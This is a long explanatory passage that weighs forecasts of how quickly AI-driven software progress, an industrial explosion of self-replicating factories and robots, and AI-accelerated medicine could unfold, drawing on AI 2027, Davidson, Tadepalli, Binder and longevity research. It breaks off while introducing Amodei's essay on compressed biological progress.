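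Training runs may not keep getting shorter, since efficiency gains used to shorten them can't also go towards stronger models. If runs stopped getting shorter, growth could never become infinite, as Ord showed, but the software stage could still be brief. Six two-month rounds fit into a year, and if each brought a ten-fold gain, the total would be a million-fold.

For retraining alone to stretch ten rounds over thirty years, each round would have to take three years. Retraining could easily lengthen an explosion from weeks to a year or two, but the explosion would last decades only if each round also achieved very little.

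### Earlier models and the limits of software

Tom Davidson's 2023 model is the main predecessor of these forecasts. As AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) explains, Davidson used the human brain as a guide to estimate how much computation it would take to train AGI, and divided research on software and chips into many tasks. He then estimated how much more effective computing power it would take to go from AI that could do a fifth of the tasks to AI that could do them all. In the model, research sped up as AI took over tasks, so the gap closed sooner.

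Davidson's model had AGI arriving in 2040 under its original settings. Newer data on computing power and algorithms move its median dates to the late 2020s or early 2030s. The model's weakest input is the size of the gap between AI that can do a fifth of the work and AI that can do all of it, which nobody has measured. The model also includes chip research, so its estimate of three years between those two points isn't for software alone.

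*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) considers the software stage alone. According to Tadepalli, its central value for the ratio is 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, based on research in computer vision. If the first doubling takes one month, a ratio of 1.2 gives a thousand-fold improvement in about six months, as the table above shows, but a ratio of 0.4 would stretch it over centuries.

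They also had to decide how far software could improve before it reached its limits. A commenter on the online version, evidently one of the authors, says the team asked various people how much more efficient than the brain software could become and had others review the results. The commenter accepts that the true uncertainty is much wider than the team's simulations assumed, and that the team should have given more weight to very dramatic explosions.

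A higher limit makes an explosion larger, but it makes the software stage much longer only if progress is already slowing down. If the first doubling takes one month, going from a thousand-fold to a million-fold improvement adds about three days at a ratio of 2, where progress speeds up, and 87 years at a ratio of 0.7, where it slows down.

### More than a century of research in a year

In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and Lifland instead estimate how long people would take to reach each milestone without AI help or extra computing power. They then estimate how much faster AI would make the work, with the speed-up rising between milestones.

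| Starting milestone | Time people alone would need to reach the next one | How much AI speeds up software research | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years, unless the coder is already a superhuman researcher | 5 times | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25 times | July 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 250 times | November 2027 |
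| Superintelligence | | 2,000 times | April 2028 |

The times in the second column add up to 118 years, which AI compresses into about thirteen months. The starting date of March 2027 is an assumption made to fit the scenario, so the table forecasts only how long the process takes once it starts.

The speed-up matters at least as much as the distance. If AI made research five times faster and never improved on that, the 118 years would take about 24. At a constant twenty-five times, they would take less than five. (Adding median estimates is only a rough guide to the median total.)

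Kokotajlo and Lifland made three estimates of how much a superhuman AI researcher would speed up AI research. Multiplying guesses for individual gains gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. The other two methods gave 26 and 24, so they chose 25. Both depend on small surveys. In one, eight friends who work or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind compared a company with only its best researchers to one with only its median researchers. Their median estimate was that the first would progress 6.25 times faster. In another, five current or former employees of leading AI companies imagined having thirty copies of everyone, each working thirty times faster. They expected overall progress to be between 1.5 and 20 times faster.

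The later milestones are even less certain. The final estimate of 95 years has an 80 per cent range of 2.4 to a million years. The same range for the date of superintelligence is June 2027 to beyond 2100. Although the forecast is known for its one-year takeoff, it therefore implies at least a one-in-ten chance that the takeoff lasts more than seventy years. In December 2025 the forecasters added a warning that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

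### Better judgement

That same month, they published the AI Futures Project's new model, which focuses on research taste, the ability to choose a good direction, pick the right experiments and learn from their results. Once AI can write all the code, writing more of it helps less and less because the experiments still need chips. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable and could in principle keep research accelerating without more chips.

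The model's results range from a takeoff of a few months to an explosion that slows down and needs more computing power to reach superintelligence. Eli Lifland's version gave a 26 per cent chance of going from fully automated coding to superintelligence within a year, and a 43 per cent chance within three years. He then raised these chances to 30 and 60 per cent, which leaves a 40 per cent chance that the step takes more than three years or never happens. He raised them partly because the model leaves out AI's help with designing and making chips, so his final figures cover more than a software-only explosion.

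The new model also moved the typical date for full coding automation from 2027 or 2028 to about 2032, mainly because it projects less help from AI before then. A later date would give people more time with useful AI that still needs human researchers. That period would resemble the long early phase of the thirty-year claim more than anything after full automation.

### Cheaper copies are not enough

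Models based only on efficiency treat research as a single quantity, which has the strange consequence that enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli gives the example of Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. On the standard assumption, enough first-year computer science students would together do better AI research than Radford.

To avoid this, Tadepalli divides AI research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much research it produces on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. In his model, a software-only explosion happens only if both improve quickly enough.

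If only efficiency improved, AI would do some tasks at almost no cost, but people would still slow down the rest. If only capability improved, AI could do more kinds of work, but the same computing power would have to be split among them.

For each kind of progress, Tadepalli calculates a ratio like Eth and Davidson's. The ratio for efficiency compares the growth rates of software efficiency and research staff. By his pooled estimate, software has recently become about 2.5 times as efficient each year. Research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold a year. The ratio is 1.07, with a 95 per cent range of 0.45 to 2.52.

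He bases the capability ratio on METR's time horizon, which doubled every 131 days from 2023, compared with an average of 196 days from 2019. He attributes 46 per cent of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power. He estimates from the lengths of METR's tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60 per cent of the work that only people could do before. The resulting ratio is 3.45, well above the threshold, although its range extends below 1.

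Tadepalli then ran 200,000 simulations with different plausible values. In 49 per cent of them, both ratios were above 1. He warns that this isn't the probability of an explosion, because the ranges of values reflect the spread of published evidence and the data are poor. His firmer result is that efficiency was the lower ratio in 80 per cent of simulations, so it is more likely to be the limiting factor.

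Efficiency is also the main source of uncertainty. None of the simulations in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85 per cent of those in the fastest fifth did. The central estimate of 1.07 would no longer be above 1 if it were about 7 per cent lower. Even if the estimate is right, the acceleration would be slight, since each doubling of cumulative research would eventually raise the growth rate by only about 5 per cent. For years, this might look much like steady exponential growth.

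Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments' need for computing power, which could make an explosion harder. It also treats AI that chooses experiments better than any human as only more efficient at that task. The AI Futures Project expects this kind of judgement to be the main driver of an explosion, so Tadepalli may understate the case for one. His model also never reaches full automation, because people always do some small share of the work.

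A 2026 working paper by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, *When does automating AI research produce explosive growth?*, extends the feedback loop beyond software. As Tadepalli describes it, AI is one sector in an economy where progress in each sector can help the others. An explosion that would die out with software alone might then continue with help from other sectors. But if that help came from better chips or new factories, the explosion would also have to wait for them to be built.

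### What AI was doing by late 2026

AI companies say AI is already speeding up their research. In September 2026 Anthropic said its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. People still supervised this work. Anthropic arrived at these figures by dividing its research into 378 categories, weighting them by the staff time they took, and rating how far each was automated.

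Anthropic produced these figures itself, using its own models to make the ratings. Tadepalli couldn't use the data in his calculations because the company published only totals, without the list of tasks or the individual ratings.

Even if AI did its 26 per cent share of the work instantly and people spread themselves over the remaining 74 per cent, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast. AI may also help with work it doesn't lead, so the total effect could be larger. Without that help, AI would have to do at least half of the work to double the speed, even if it did its share instantly.

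In the same month, OpenAI said that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". It meant a system that could do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days, while people directed it and set the priorities. This fits Kokotajlo and Lifland's expectation that AI would learn to run experiments before it learned to choose them.

Better outside evidence on efficiency exists, but it is imprecise. Gundlach and colleagues used the prices of freely available models to estimate how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed score on graduate-level science questions was falling. Tadepalli reports their estimate as a 3.2-fold fall per year after removing the effect of better hardware, with a range from 1.5-fold to almost 7-fold. The low end would make a software-only explosion unlikely at the recent rate of hiring, while the high end would favour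 one.

None of these measurements directly tests whether progress could sustain itself, because companies have been hiring more people and buying more chips while AI has taken on more research. In a software-only explosion, progress would have to keep accelerating after the number of people and chips stopped growing. Companies could make the estimates more useful by publishing how efficiency changes when they add AI researchers but not chips, though they may prefer to keep this information from rivals.

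### What would make the software stage last decades?

The published forecasts mostly give lengths from months to a few years, but they begin and end at different points.

| Forecast | From | To | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson, if progress accelerates | AI that can do all AI research | Dramatically more advanced AI | Potentially months |
| Kokotajlo and Lifland | Superhuman coder | Superintelligence | About one year (median) |
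| Lifland, including help from hardware | Fully automated coding | Superintelligence | 60% chance of less than three years |
| Davidson's 2023 model, including hardware | AI that can do a fifth of the tasks | AI that can do all of them | About three years |

Tadepalli's model gives a condition for an explosion but not its duration. In the earlier table, a thousand-fold improvement at his central efficiency ratio of 1.07 takes eight months if automation brings a large initial leap, or four years if it doesn't.

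The software stage could last decades if AI became a very good research assistant but never more than that. At a constant four-fold speed-up, the 118 years of human research in AI 2027 would take about 30 years. For the speed-up to stay near four-fold while AI improved in other ways, AI would have to remain poor at choosing experiments, or computing power would have to limit research so strictly that better choices hardly mattered. A constant speed-up is hard to believe if AI gets better at choosing experiments as its other abilities improve.

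This stage could also last decades if AI can do all the research but improvements quickly become harder to find. A ratio of 0.7 is within Eth and Davidson's range for fixed chips, and if the first doubling takes six months, a thousand-fold improvement would take 27 years. But this assumes that millions of AI researchers would at first make progress no faster than today's human researchers. If they started six times faster, the same improvement would take 4.5 years, and the stage would last decades only if superintelligence required a much larger improvement.

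The thirty-year sequence is more plausible if software progress soon slows than if it explodes. AI might improve thirty-fold in the first year of automated research before progress slows. People would then have systems good enough to help with medicine and manufacturing but not yet far beyond human understanding.

However, the stage would probably not remain software-only for thirty years, because developers would keep buying chips and using them to run larger experiments and more AI researchers. A slow software stage would therefore last for decades only if more and better chips also failed to speed it up.

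## Chips, factories and robots

If better software isn't enough to keep progress going, AI can advance only as fast as the supply of chips grows, and making chips requires factories, electricity and metals. Expanding the supply of these takes longer than writing software, so a Singularity that has to wait for them could last decades. But robots might eventually build more robots and factories, and physical production would then speed up too, in what researchers call an industrial explosion.

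### From programs to mines

In *Three types of intelligence explosion*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) describe three ways AI could speed up its own development: by improving its software, improving chip technology, or increasing the number of chips that industry makes. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, and a "full-stack" explosion, which also involves chips and factories, to spread power more widely.

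Software and hardware improvements take very different amounts of time to deploy. A developer can copy a better program onto a million chips almost at once. A better chip needs at least a production run in an existing plant, and perhaps new machines. Making more chips means building new plants and power stations. If there are too few people to build and run all this, the feedback depends on the whole of industry, including mines and the factories that make robots.

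| What AI improves | What someone has to build | Typical pace today |
|---|---|---|
| Software | Nothing, or a newly trained model | Weeks to months for each new model |
| Chip technology | New chips, sometimes new machines to make them | Computing power per dollar doubles in about two years |
| Chip production | Plants, lithography machines, power supply | One to two years for most factories, longer for some |
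| All industry | Mines, power stations, robots, factories | The number of robots last doubled in six years |

In Forethought's research note *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start later than the intelligence explosion and to go more slowly. AI can learn office work from huge numbers of documents, while data on physical work is expensive to collect. A developer who has trained a powerful model can also run millions of copies straight away, but making millions of robots would take years even with a perfected design.

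People could do the physical work at first, with AI directing them. A worker might wear a phone whose camera lets an AI system watch the job and give advice, while other systems reorganise the factory. According to the note's guesses, better workers would double output, better-run firms would triple it, and people moving from office jobs to manual ones would double it again. Multiplying these rough guesses gives about a ten-fold increase, but even a much smaller gain would allow a construction boom before robots were good enough to replace anyone.

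### The case for a twenty-year delay

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff*, a forum post, gives the most explicit recent argument for a delay of decades. In the post, RSI (recursive self-improvement) refers to AI taking over the existing process of building new models without inventing anything fundamentally different.

*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* begins by distinguishing reasoning from learning. Language models can already reason 100 to 1,000 times faster than people. But they gain deep new skills only when someone trains the next model, and even a fully automated staff would have to wait weeks or months for the computation. An AGI built this way could eventually learn any job, but it might need many rounds of training to master an unfamiliar kind of engineering. It would have no great advantage over humanity in inventing a better kind of AI.

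More chips would make the rounds faster, but the post forecasts that growth in computing power will slow at about the time this AGI arrives. Growth is already slower from 2028, and from about 2032 retiring old chips begin to cancel out much of the new production. Human industry can't provide another quick thousand-fold increase, so it has to come from robots.

| Years | Stage |
|---|---|
| 2028 to 2032 | AI automates the building of new models and becomes a slow-learning AGI |
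| 2030 to 2034 | AGI makes robots useful for most kinds of work |
| 2034 to 2039 | The automated robot industry can support as much chip production as human industry |
| 2044 to 2050 | Production of computing power has grown a thousand-fold |

The third stage takes three to five years because factories have to switch to making robots. The post bases this on the AI chip industry, which needed five or six years for a similar change, and on the present size of the car industry. In the last stage, production doubles every year for ten years, growing 1,024-fold. Building a new model would then take a thousandth of the time, and research that would have taken the AGI centuries would take months. The post concludes that the inventions needed for superintelligence, and for a software-only explosion, would probably arrive by 2040 to 2045 and certainly by 2050.

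The author calls this an upper bound, because a breakthrough could come at any moment and the chips to exploit it already exist. In the comments, the author gives a 50 per cent chance of takeoff by 2032, and is confident only that it would come by 2060 unless a ban, a pause or some other disruption prevented it. The author therefore argues that a delay of decades is possible without anyone choosing it, but thinks a much shorter wait is about as likely.

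The upper bound could also be too low. If the robot industry doubled every two years instead of every year, the last stage would end between 2054 and 2059. A thousand times as many chips also may not make each round a thousand times shorter. A two-month training run would have to finish in under an hour and a half, but some training steps can't start until earlier ones have finished. Developers could run a thousand experiments side by side instead, but then they couldn't use the results of one to design another. If rounds have a minimum length, as Toby Ord expects, the wait could exceed the post's upper bound.

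### Will chips and money run short?

Most commenters thought the timetable was too slow. One said models had been improving so fast that superintelligence seemed no further away than 2030. Another objected that if nothing substantially new arrived until the 2040s, it would be the longest gap between major industrial advances since at least the invention of flight.

In a reply to them, one author claimed that more than 90 per cent of progress in algorithms follows from growth in computing power, so slower growth in chips would slow down the algorithms too. The author added that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, took more than sixty years to invent. A commenter found this misleading, because earlier computers were far too slow to run a useful transformer. But that also supports the author's broader point, since a good algorithm may be unusable until hardware improves.

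The commenters had better arguments about the chips themselves. They pointed to the faster chips and improved packaging that Nvidia plans for 2028 and later. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes chips for Nvidia and others, is short of factory space in 2026 and 2027, but it has strong reason to avoid another shortage. Google designs its own AI chips, and China is investing heavily.

The author answered that the scarcest item is the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machine, which prints the finest patterns on a chip. Transistors hardly shrink any more, and newer chips need more EUV machine time per wafer. The computing power that industry produces each year therefore can't grow much faster than the number of EUV machines, and new factory buildings wouldn't help without more of them.

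Vladimir_Nesov argues in *Slowdown After 2028* that spending on training can't keep rising at its present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI becomes a transformative commercial success. Without that success, repeating this decade's growth in training computation would take until about 2050. It is still uncertain whether AI will succeed on that scale, since the reported yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together is less than a fifth of what four large technology companies plan to invest in 2026.

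Investors might also pay for robots before they are worth buying. One commenter expected this to bring mass production forward by several years, because governments and companies had already invested heavily in chips for strategic reasons. Another noted that robots are already a $50 billion industry, five times as large as twenty years ago, and that optimists forecast $2.5 trillion by 2035. The industry has doubled every eight or nine years on average, and would have to double about every year and a half to meet that forecast.

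Humanoid robots, the kind most likely to fill ordinary human jobs, are at an earlier stage. According to figures the author quotes in reply, about 85 per cent are sold in China, where three-quarters of demand comes from education and research. Some buyers are government-backed training centres that sell data back to the manufacturers, so few customers are buying these robots for the useful work they do. The author expects yearly revenue from robots to reach the car industry's $2 trillion to $3 trillion at some point between 2034 and 2039, so even the optimists' forecast for 2035 falls within the post's timetable.

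### An economy that makes its own workers

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that physical growth could become far faster than at any time in industrial history. So far machines have needed people, so a second factory is little use without people to staff it. But if AI and robots could do almost all skilled work, they could mine the ore, build the power stations and assemble more robots. The stock of machines could then double many times before any resource ran out.

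They illustrate this with automated factories that can each build another factory in two years. If three-quarters of them are building factories at any time, their number grows by 75% every two years and doubles in about two and a half years.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) replaces the invented factories with American government statistics on what 402 industries buy from one another. Making steel takes electricity and machinery, for example, and making machinery takes steel. Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, uses these figures and a method from John von Neumann to calculate how fast the whole system could reproduce itself. With robots and chips in place of workers, output could double in about a year, or in well under two years after allowing for construction delays.

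This is possible mainly because an automated economy could reinvest much more of its output. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Binder finds that an automated economy that reinvested only half its output would still double every 20 months. He assumes no new inventions after AGI, so his estimate doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion.

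It depends on having enough robots to begin with. In 2025 MacAskill and Moorhouse guessed that manufacturers were making about 10,000 humanoid robots a year. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells a child-sized one for around $13,500, and Tesla reportedly hopes to sell a full-sized one for $20,000. If a $30,000 robot could replace a worker paid $30 an hour and work day and night, it would earn back its price in six weeks.

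Even if a robot pays for itself in six weeks, the number of robots would take longer to double. Forethought points out that today's price includes only a small share of the factory's cost, because the owner expects to use the building for many years. If the number of robots doubled every few months, new factories would have to be built at the same pace, at much greater cost. Tesla finished its Shanghai plant in 168 days, according to Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, but most factories take one to two years. Forethought estimates that the first doubling would take about a year, after allowing for cheap AI engineers and managers.

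Binder expects the transition to take longer than later doublings, because today's economy has plenty of shops and restaurants but few of the machine tools that make other machines. Total production would need several years to double. Electricity generation would double in about four years and again in another two, while robot production rose from almost nothing to tens of millions. Prices of physical goods would rise at first as investors outbid everyone else for materials, so ordinary households might experience the start of an industrial explosion as a shortage.

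### Where the calculation could fail

A commenter on Binder's first post thought that the most advanced chips might hold back growth, perhaps by the fourth doubling if not the first. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, and that builders can make up for long waits by expanding production in advance. But he acknowledged that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that his data might not show such a bottleneck within a larger sector.

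The timing of the industrial explosion depends heavily on which chips robots need. Another commenter suggested that it would be hard to make many more EUV machines quickly, but much easier to make more of the older kinds of chip. If robots can run on older chips, the industrial explosion could begin even while a shortage of EUV machines holds back the training of the best models. If they need the newest chips, robot makers and AI developers would compete for the same supply.

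Plausible estimates of the computing power needed to replace a worker span a factor of ten thousand. Binder's central estimate is that one server with eight AI chips can do the work of about 130 people. Such a server draws about 12 kilowatts, so ten million workers would need roughly a gigawatt, the output of a large power station. If the computing power needed is at the high end of the range, electricity alone would make early growth much slower.

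Some jobs may stay hard to automate for years. Binder argues that this matters less than it seems, because people freed from other work could do the remaining tasks. If robots can do nineteen tasks out of twenty, production can grow twenty-fold, or a little over four doublings, before it needs more people. This argument works well if the remaining task is easy to learn, such as tidying a building site, but badly if it is repairing an EUV machine, which people from other jobs can't learn in a month.

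Fuel is a more predictable problem. Building the equipment for an economy four times as large would use up most of the remaining oil. Coal would last much longer, but burning it would do terrible damage to the climate. Binder calculates that an economy that switched to solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would take closer to two years than one to double. Poorer metal ores would slow growth only slightly, because mining accounts for about 1 per cent of output.

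One commenter asked who would want all these goods, since nobody buys a car every other day. Others replied that rival states could spend unlimited amounts on weapons, and that rulers might want to rebuild the world to suit an ideology. The commenter thought these outcomes were possible but much stranger than ordinary growth. The objection is encouraging for someone hoping for a peaceful thirty-year Singularity, because people who had enough might let the factories stop doubling.

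### Doubling in days or weeks

MacAskill and Moorhouse think that factories could eventually double far faster than once a year, because some living things already do. Fruit flies have brains, digestive systems and limbs, yet in good conditions their total mass can double in less than a week. Duckweed, a small floating plant, can double in less than 48 hours, and one bacterium does so in under ten minutes. Engineers can also plan ahead, which evolution can't, by accepting slow growth now to build something that grows faster later.

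Forethought gives rats as a more cautious example, since they take about six weeks to double in number. These examples show that something complicated can copy itself quickly, but fruit flies start from food that other organisms have already made, while robots would have to start from rock. Robots would also need chips, which are more intricate than anything a fly has to produce. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that flies don't need planning permission either, as industrial projects might. They don't claim to know how fast industry could eventually grow.

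*The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* looks for a physical limit instead. An economy that runs on solar power can't grow faster than its panels generate the energy used to make them. With today's methods, a solar-powered electricity industry would take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own equipment, longer than any other industry in an automated economy. But current panels are built to last about 25 years, which takes a lot of material. In an economy that doubled every few months, lighter panels that lasted only a year would be better.

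Binder's design, developed with an AI model's help, combines such panels with energy storage and 1,000-kilometre power lines. It generates the energy needed to build it in about ten days. Once he includes factories, construction delays and transport, the shortest possible doubling time is between about ten days and a month. The panels depend on a kind of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale. The calculation also leaves out robots and chips, which have longer supply chains, so it gives a maximum growth rate for energy production but can't show that the whole economy would grow that fast.

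### About thirteen doublings on Earth

Fast growth would soon run into a larger limit. People use about 20 terawatts (20 trillion watts) of power, and Earth absorbs roughly 120,000 terawatts of sunlight, 6,000 times as much. After about 13 doublings, human energy use would equal all the sunlight the planet absorbs.

If energy use doubled every year, in about 13 years it would match the rate at which Earth absorbs energy from sunlight. After thirty years, it would be a billion times today's level and nearly 180,000 times that rate. Output therefore couldn't double every year for thirty years on Earth unless it grew without using more energy.

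Greater efficiency can help heavy industry only a little. According to Part 4 of Binder's series, the best iron and aluminium plants already use only about twice the energy that the laws of physics require, so their efficiency could at most roughly double. This is a limit on making things rather than on progress in general, because software and medicine could improve a great deal without more energy.

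Growth would probably slow before the thirteenth doubling, because capturing all the sunlight would leave none for forests, crops or oceans. Binder estimates that solar panels on all of the world's land would supply about 6,000 terawatts, a little over eight doublings from today's level. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a hundredfold increase, or between six and seven doublings. With present designs, that increase would take about 20 billion tonnes of copper, three times as much as geologists expect to find in ordinary deposits, so builders would have to use poorer ores or other metals.

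Reactors, or satellites that beam power down, could supply more energy than Earth gets from sunlight. But almost all of that energy would end up as heat and make the planet unbearably hot. Moving industry into space avoids this. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a thousandth of the Sun's output, used at 10 per cent efficiency, would raise energy use more than a billion-fold. So the full thirty doublings are physically possible, though nearly all of the growth would happen in space.

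How long the doublings take depends on whether robots and factories get easier to build. Based on experience in other industries, Forethought estimates that the number of robots would double between one and five times before its growth rate doubled. The table below applies this range to the ten doublings in the twenty-year post and to the thirteen that sunlight allows. It leaves out the years needed to build the first automated industry.

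| Doubling time | Ten doublings | Thirteen doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Two years throughout | 20 years | 26 years |
| One year throughout | 10 years | 13 years |
| Two years at first, halving with every three doublings | 8.7 years | 9.2 years |
| One year at first, halving with every five doublings | 5.8 years | 6.5 years |
| One year at first, halving with every three doublings | 4.4 years | 4.6 years |
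| Ten days to a month throughout | 3 to 10 months | 4 to 13 months |

The first row comes close to the thirty-year claim. If robots and factories never improved and the economy ran on clean electricity, thirteen doublings would take 26 years, and a few years of preparation would bring the total to about thirty. But during those years the number of AI systems would grow enormously, and Binder expects their inventions to transform production within a few doublings.

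Even modest improvement in the doubling time would shorten the process a lot. If the doubling time halved after every three doublings, the last stage in the twenty-year post would take about four and a half years instead of ten, and the thousand-fold increase would arrive between about 2038 and 2043. The physical side alone could stretch a Singularity to thirty years only if useful robots came late, a few machines such as EUV printers stayed scarce, or people stopped building before they reached any physical limit.

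## Medicine: whether life extension could come early

A drug company with all the chips and robots it wanted would still have to wait for patients' bodies to respond to treatment. Under the thirty-year claim, people would start living much longer in the opening stage, so medicine would have to make large gains within ten or fifteen years despite that wait.

### Escape velocity in numbers

Life expectancy at birth is how long newborn babies would live on average if, at every age, they faced the death rate recorded for that age in a single year. Subtracting someone's age from this figure does not give the years she has left. In a country where life expectancy at birth is 82, for example, the subtraction would give a woman of 85 minus three years. The gerontologist Aubrey de Grey explains in *Escape Velocity* (2004) that people can expect to live longer than the subtraction suggests, partly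 because they have already survived to their present age and partly because death rates at each age tend to fall during their lives.

Longevity escape velocity concerns how many years a person has left to live. At the ages when most people die, the yearly risk of death rises by about 10 per cent with each year of age. De Grey reasoned that if medicine also cut the risk at every age by about 10 per cent a year, the two changes would cancel out, and a person's risk of death and remaining life expectancy would stay the same as she aged.

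The table below applies this to a 70-year-old whose risk of dying within a year is 2 per cent. It assumes that both rates compound continuously and that progress never slows.

| Yearly fall in death rates at every age | Her yearly risk at 80 | Years she can expect to live from 70 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.4% | 15 |
| 2% | 4.5% | 17 |
| 5% | 3.3% | 21 |
| 8% | 2.4% | 30 |
| 10% | 2% | 50 |
| 12% | 1.6% | No finite average |

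At 5 per cent a year, half the rate needed for escape velocity, she gains only about six years. Most of the gain comes from the last few percentage points before escape velocity. At 12 per cent the average lifespan has no limit, because on these assumptions more than a third of people like her would never die. This steep rise explains de Grey's claim that, if death rates kept falling by 10 per cent a year, the first person to reach 1,000 would probably be only five to ten years younger than the first to reach 150.

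If death rates fall by 10 per cent a year, they halve about every seven years. One treatment that halved the 70-year-old's risk for the rest of her life would give her about five more years. To reach escape velocity, researchers would have to halve the risk again every seven years or so, indefinitely. De Grey thought that early treatments which increased healthy lifespan by 30 per cent would give the first patients another twenty years in which to benefit from better ones.

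In 2004 he guessed that effective treatments for people were at least 25 years away and might take 100. He was more hopeful about mice, and thought that with about $100 million a year, researchers had a good chance of tripling the remaining lives of middle-aged mice within ten years. Nobody had done this by 2014.

### A quarter of a year per year

Even the best long-run record of rising life expectancy is well below escape velocity, which requires a gain of at least one year per year. In 2002 the demographers Jim Oeppen and James Vaupel reported that women's life expectancy at birth, in the country where it was highest at the time, had risen by about three months per year since 1840. At that pace, life expectancy would rise by seven and a half years over the next thirty years, and going from 85 to 150 would take 260 years.

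For older adults to gain a quarter of a year of life expectancy each year, their death rates must fall by about 2.5 per cent annually, a quarter of what escape velocity requires. Even this comparison overstates past progress for older adults, because much of the early rise in life expectancy came from saving children, which did little for people who were already old.

Gains in life expectancy have slowed since 1990. *Implausibility of radical life extension in humans in the twenty-first century* (2024), by S. Jay Olshansky and co-authors, examined some of the world's longest-lived populations from 1990 to 2019. William Mair, a biologist interviewed in Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), says the study found that average life expectancy rose but maximum lifespan did not change. According to an unsigned online summary of the paper,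 only South Korea and Hong Kong made rapid gains, and only for a time. The paper estimates that at most 15 per cent of women and 5 per cent of men are likely to reach 100, according to sportärztezeitung's *Lebensverlängerung im 21. Jahrhundert*.

Olshansky told TIME (2024) that in 1990 his group predicted that gains in life expectancy would slow at the start of the twenty-first century. Because this forecast came true, it deserves more weight than an explanation produced afterwards. Gains have been particularly weak in the United States. *Healthy Long-Lived Human Beings* reports that American life expectancy grew by about 0.3 per cent a year fifty years ago, but by only about 0.05 per cent a year recently. At the slower rate, it would take about five centuries to reach 100 years.

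Advocates of life extension reply that the trend comes from treating one disease at a time. Fight Aging!'s *Progress Isn't Fast Enough, But Betting Against Radical Life Extension this Century* argues that medicine aimed at the causes of ageing should do much better over several decades, though it concedes that no such treatment has reached patients on a large scale. *No limit to maximal lifespan in humans* (Blagosklonny, 2021) similarly argues that treating separate diseases lets people live longer while ill, whereas slowing ageing in animals postpones the diseases and also raises the maximum lifespan.

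Olshansky's paper allows for this reply, since it calls radical life extension unlikely *unless* medicine can markedly slow biological ageing. The trend is strong evidence that improving today's medicine will not be enough, but it provides little evidence about a kind of treatment not yet in wide use.

Animal experiments give some reason for hope. According to *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, silencing a single gene can nearly double a worm's lifespan, and resetting cells to a younger state has extended the remaining lives of old animals. But results in short-lived species may exaggerate what the same methods would do for people. De Grey himself argued that eating less, or taking a drug that imitates the effect, would add roughly the same number of years in long-lived species as in short-lived ones, not the same percentage. On that view, if eating less made a rat live 30 per cent longer,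 a gain of less than a year, it would add only about that much time to a human life.

De Grey proposed repairing the damage of ageing instead of slowing its build-up. *Self‐Giving and Reflections on Life Extension*, co-written by a specialist in cancer cells, doubts that this kind of approach can let people live as long as they choose. It argues that the body's systems are so interdependent that stopping ageing without serious side effects would be extremely complicated.

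### From an idea to a prescription

A new drug usually starts with a target, often a protein that seems to drive a disease. Chemists design a molecule that acts on the target and test it in cells and animals. Trials in people follow, normally in three phases. A small trial checks safety, a larger one looks for signs that the drug works, and a third, often with thousands of patients, compares it with a placebo or the existing treatment. If regulators accept the results, the company still has to make the drug in large quantities to a consistent standard.

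AI can shorten the search for a drug target and the design of the molecule. It can also choose doses, find suitable patients, analyse the results, write the application for approval and plan the factory. But cells have to grow, side effects take time to appear in animals, and a trial that measures five-year survival can't finish until at least five years after the last patient joins.

Suppose a drug takes five years to find and test in animals, six years for human trials and one year for approval. If AI cut the first stage to a year and approval to a month, the drug would still take about seven years instead of twelve. Going much faster would require shorter trials.

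Official procedures can add further delays. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* notes that a key meeting of American regulators on Pfizer's COVID vaccine took place almost a month after the company announced its final trial results, possibly because the regulator must give at least 15 days' public notice. A month's delay would matter a lot if everything else took a year, though it hardly matters in a twelve-year project.

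Early results suggest that AI has so far been better at designing molecules than at choosing what they should target. In a 2024 review, Jayatunga and colleagues estimated that drugs discovered with AI passed the first phase of human trials 80 to 90 per cent of the time, well above the industry's usual rate. The second phase tests whether a drug works, and even a well-designed molecule will fail if its target doesn't affect the disease. About 40 per cent of the AI-discovered drugs passed this phase, close to the historical average, though the sample was small.

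Insilico Medicine's drug rentosertib is a more encouraging case, because AI helped choose the target as well as design the molecule. The drug treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a trial of 71 patients published in 2025, those on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air after twelve weeks, while those on the placebo lost 20. The trial was too small and short to show whether patients live longer.

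### A century of biology in a decade

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the best-known case for rapid medical progress in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (not the critical account of Kurzweil with the same title, discussed earlier). He imagines AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, with millions of copies each working ten to a hundred times faster than a person. He predicts that this AI would compress the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress into 5 to 10 years.

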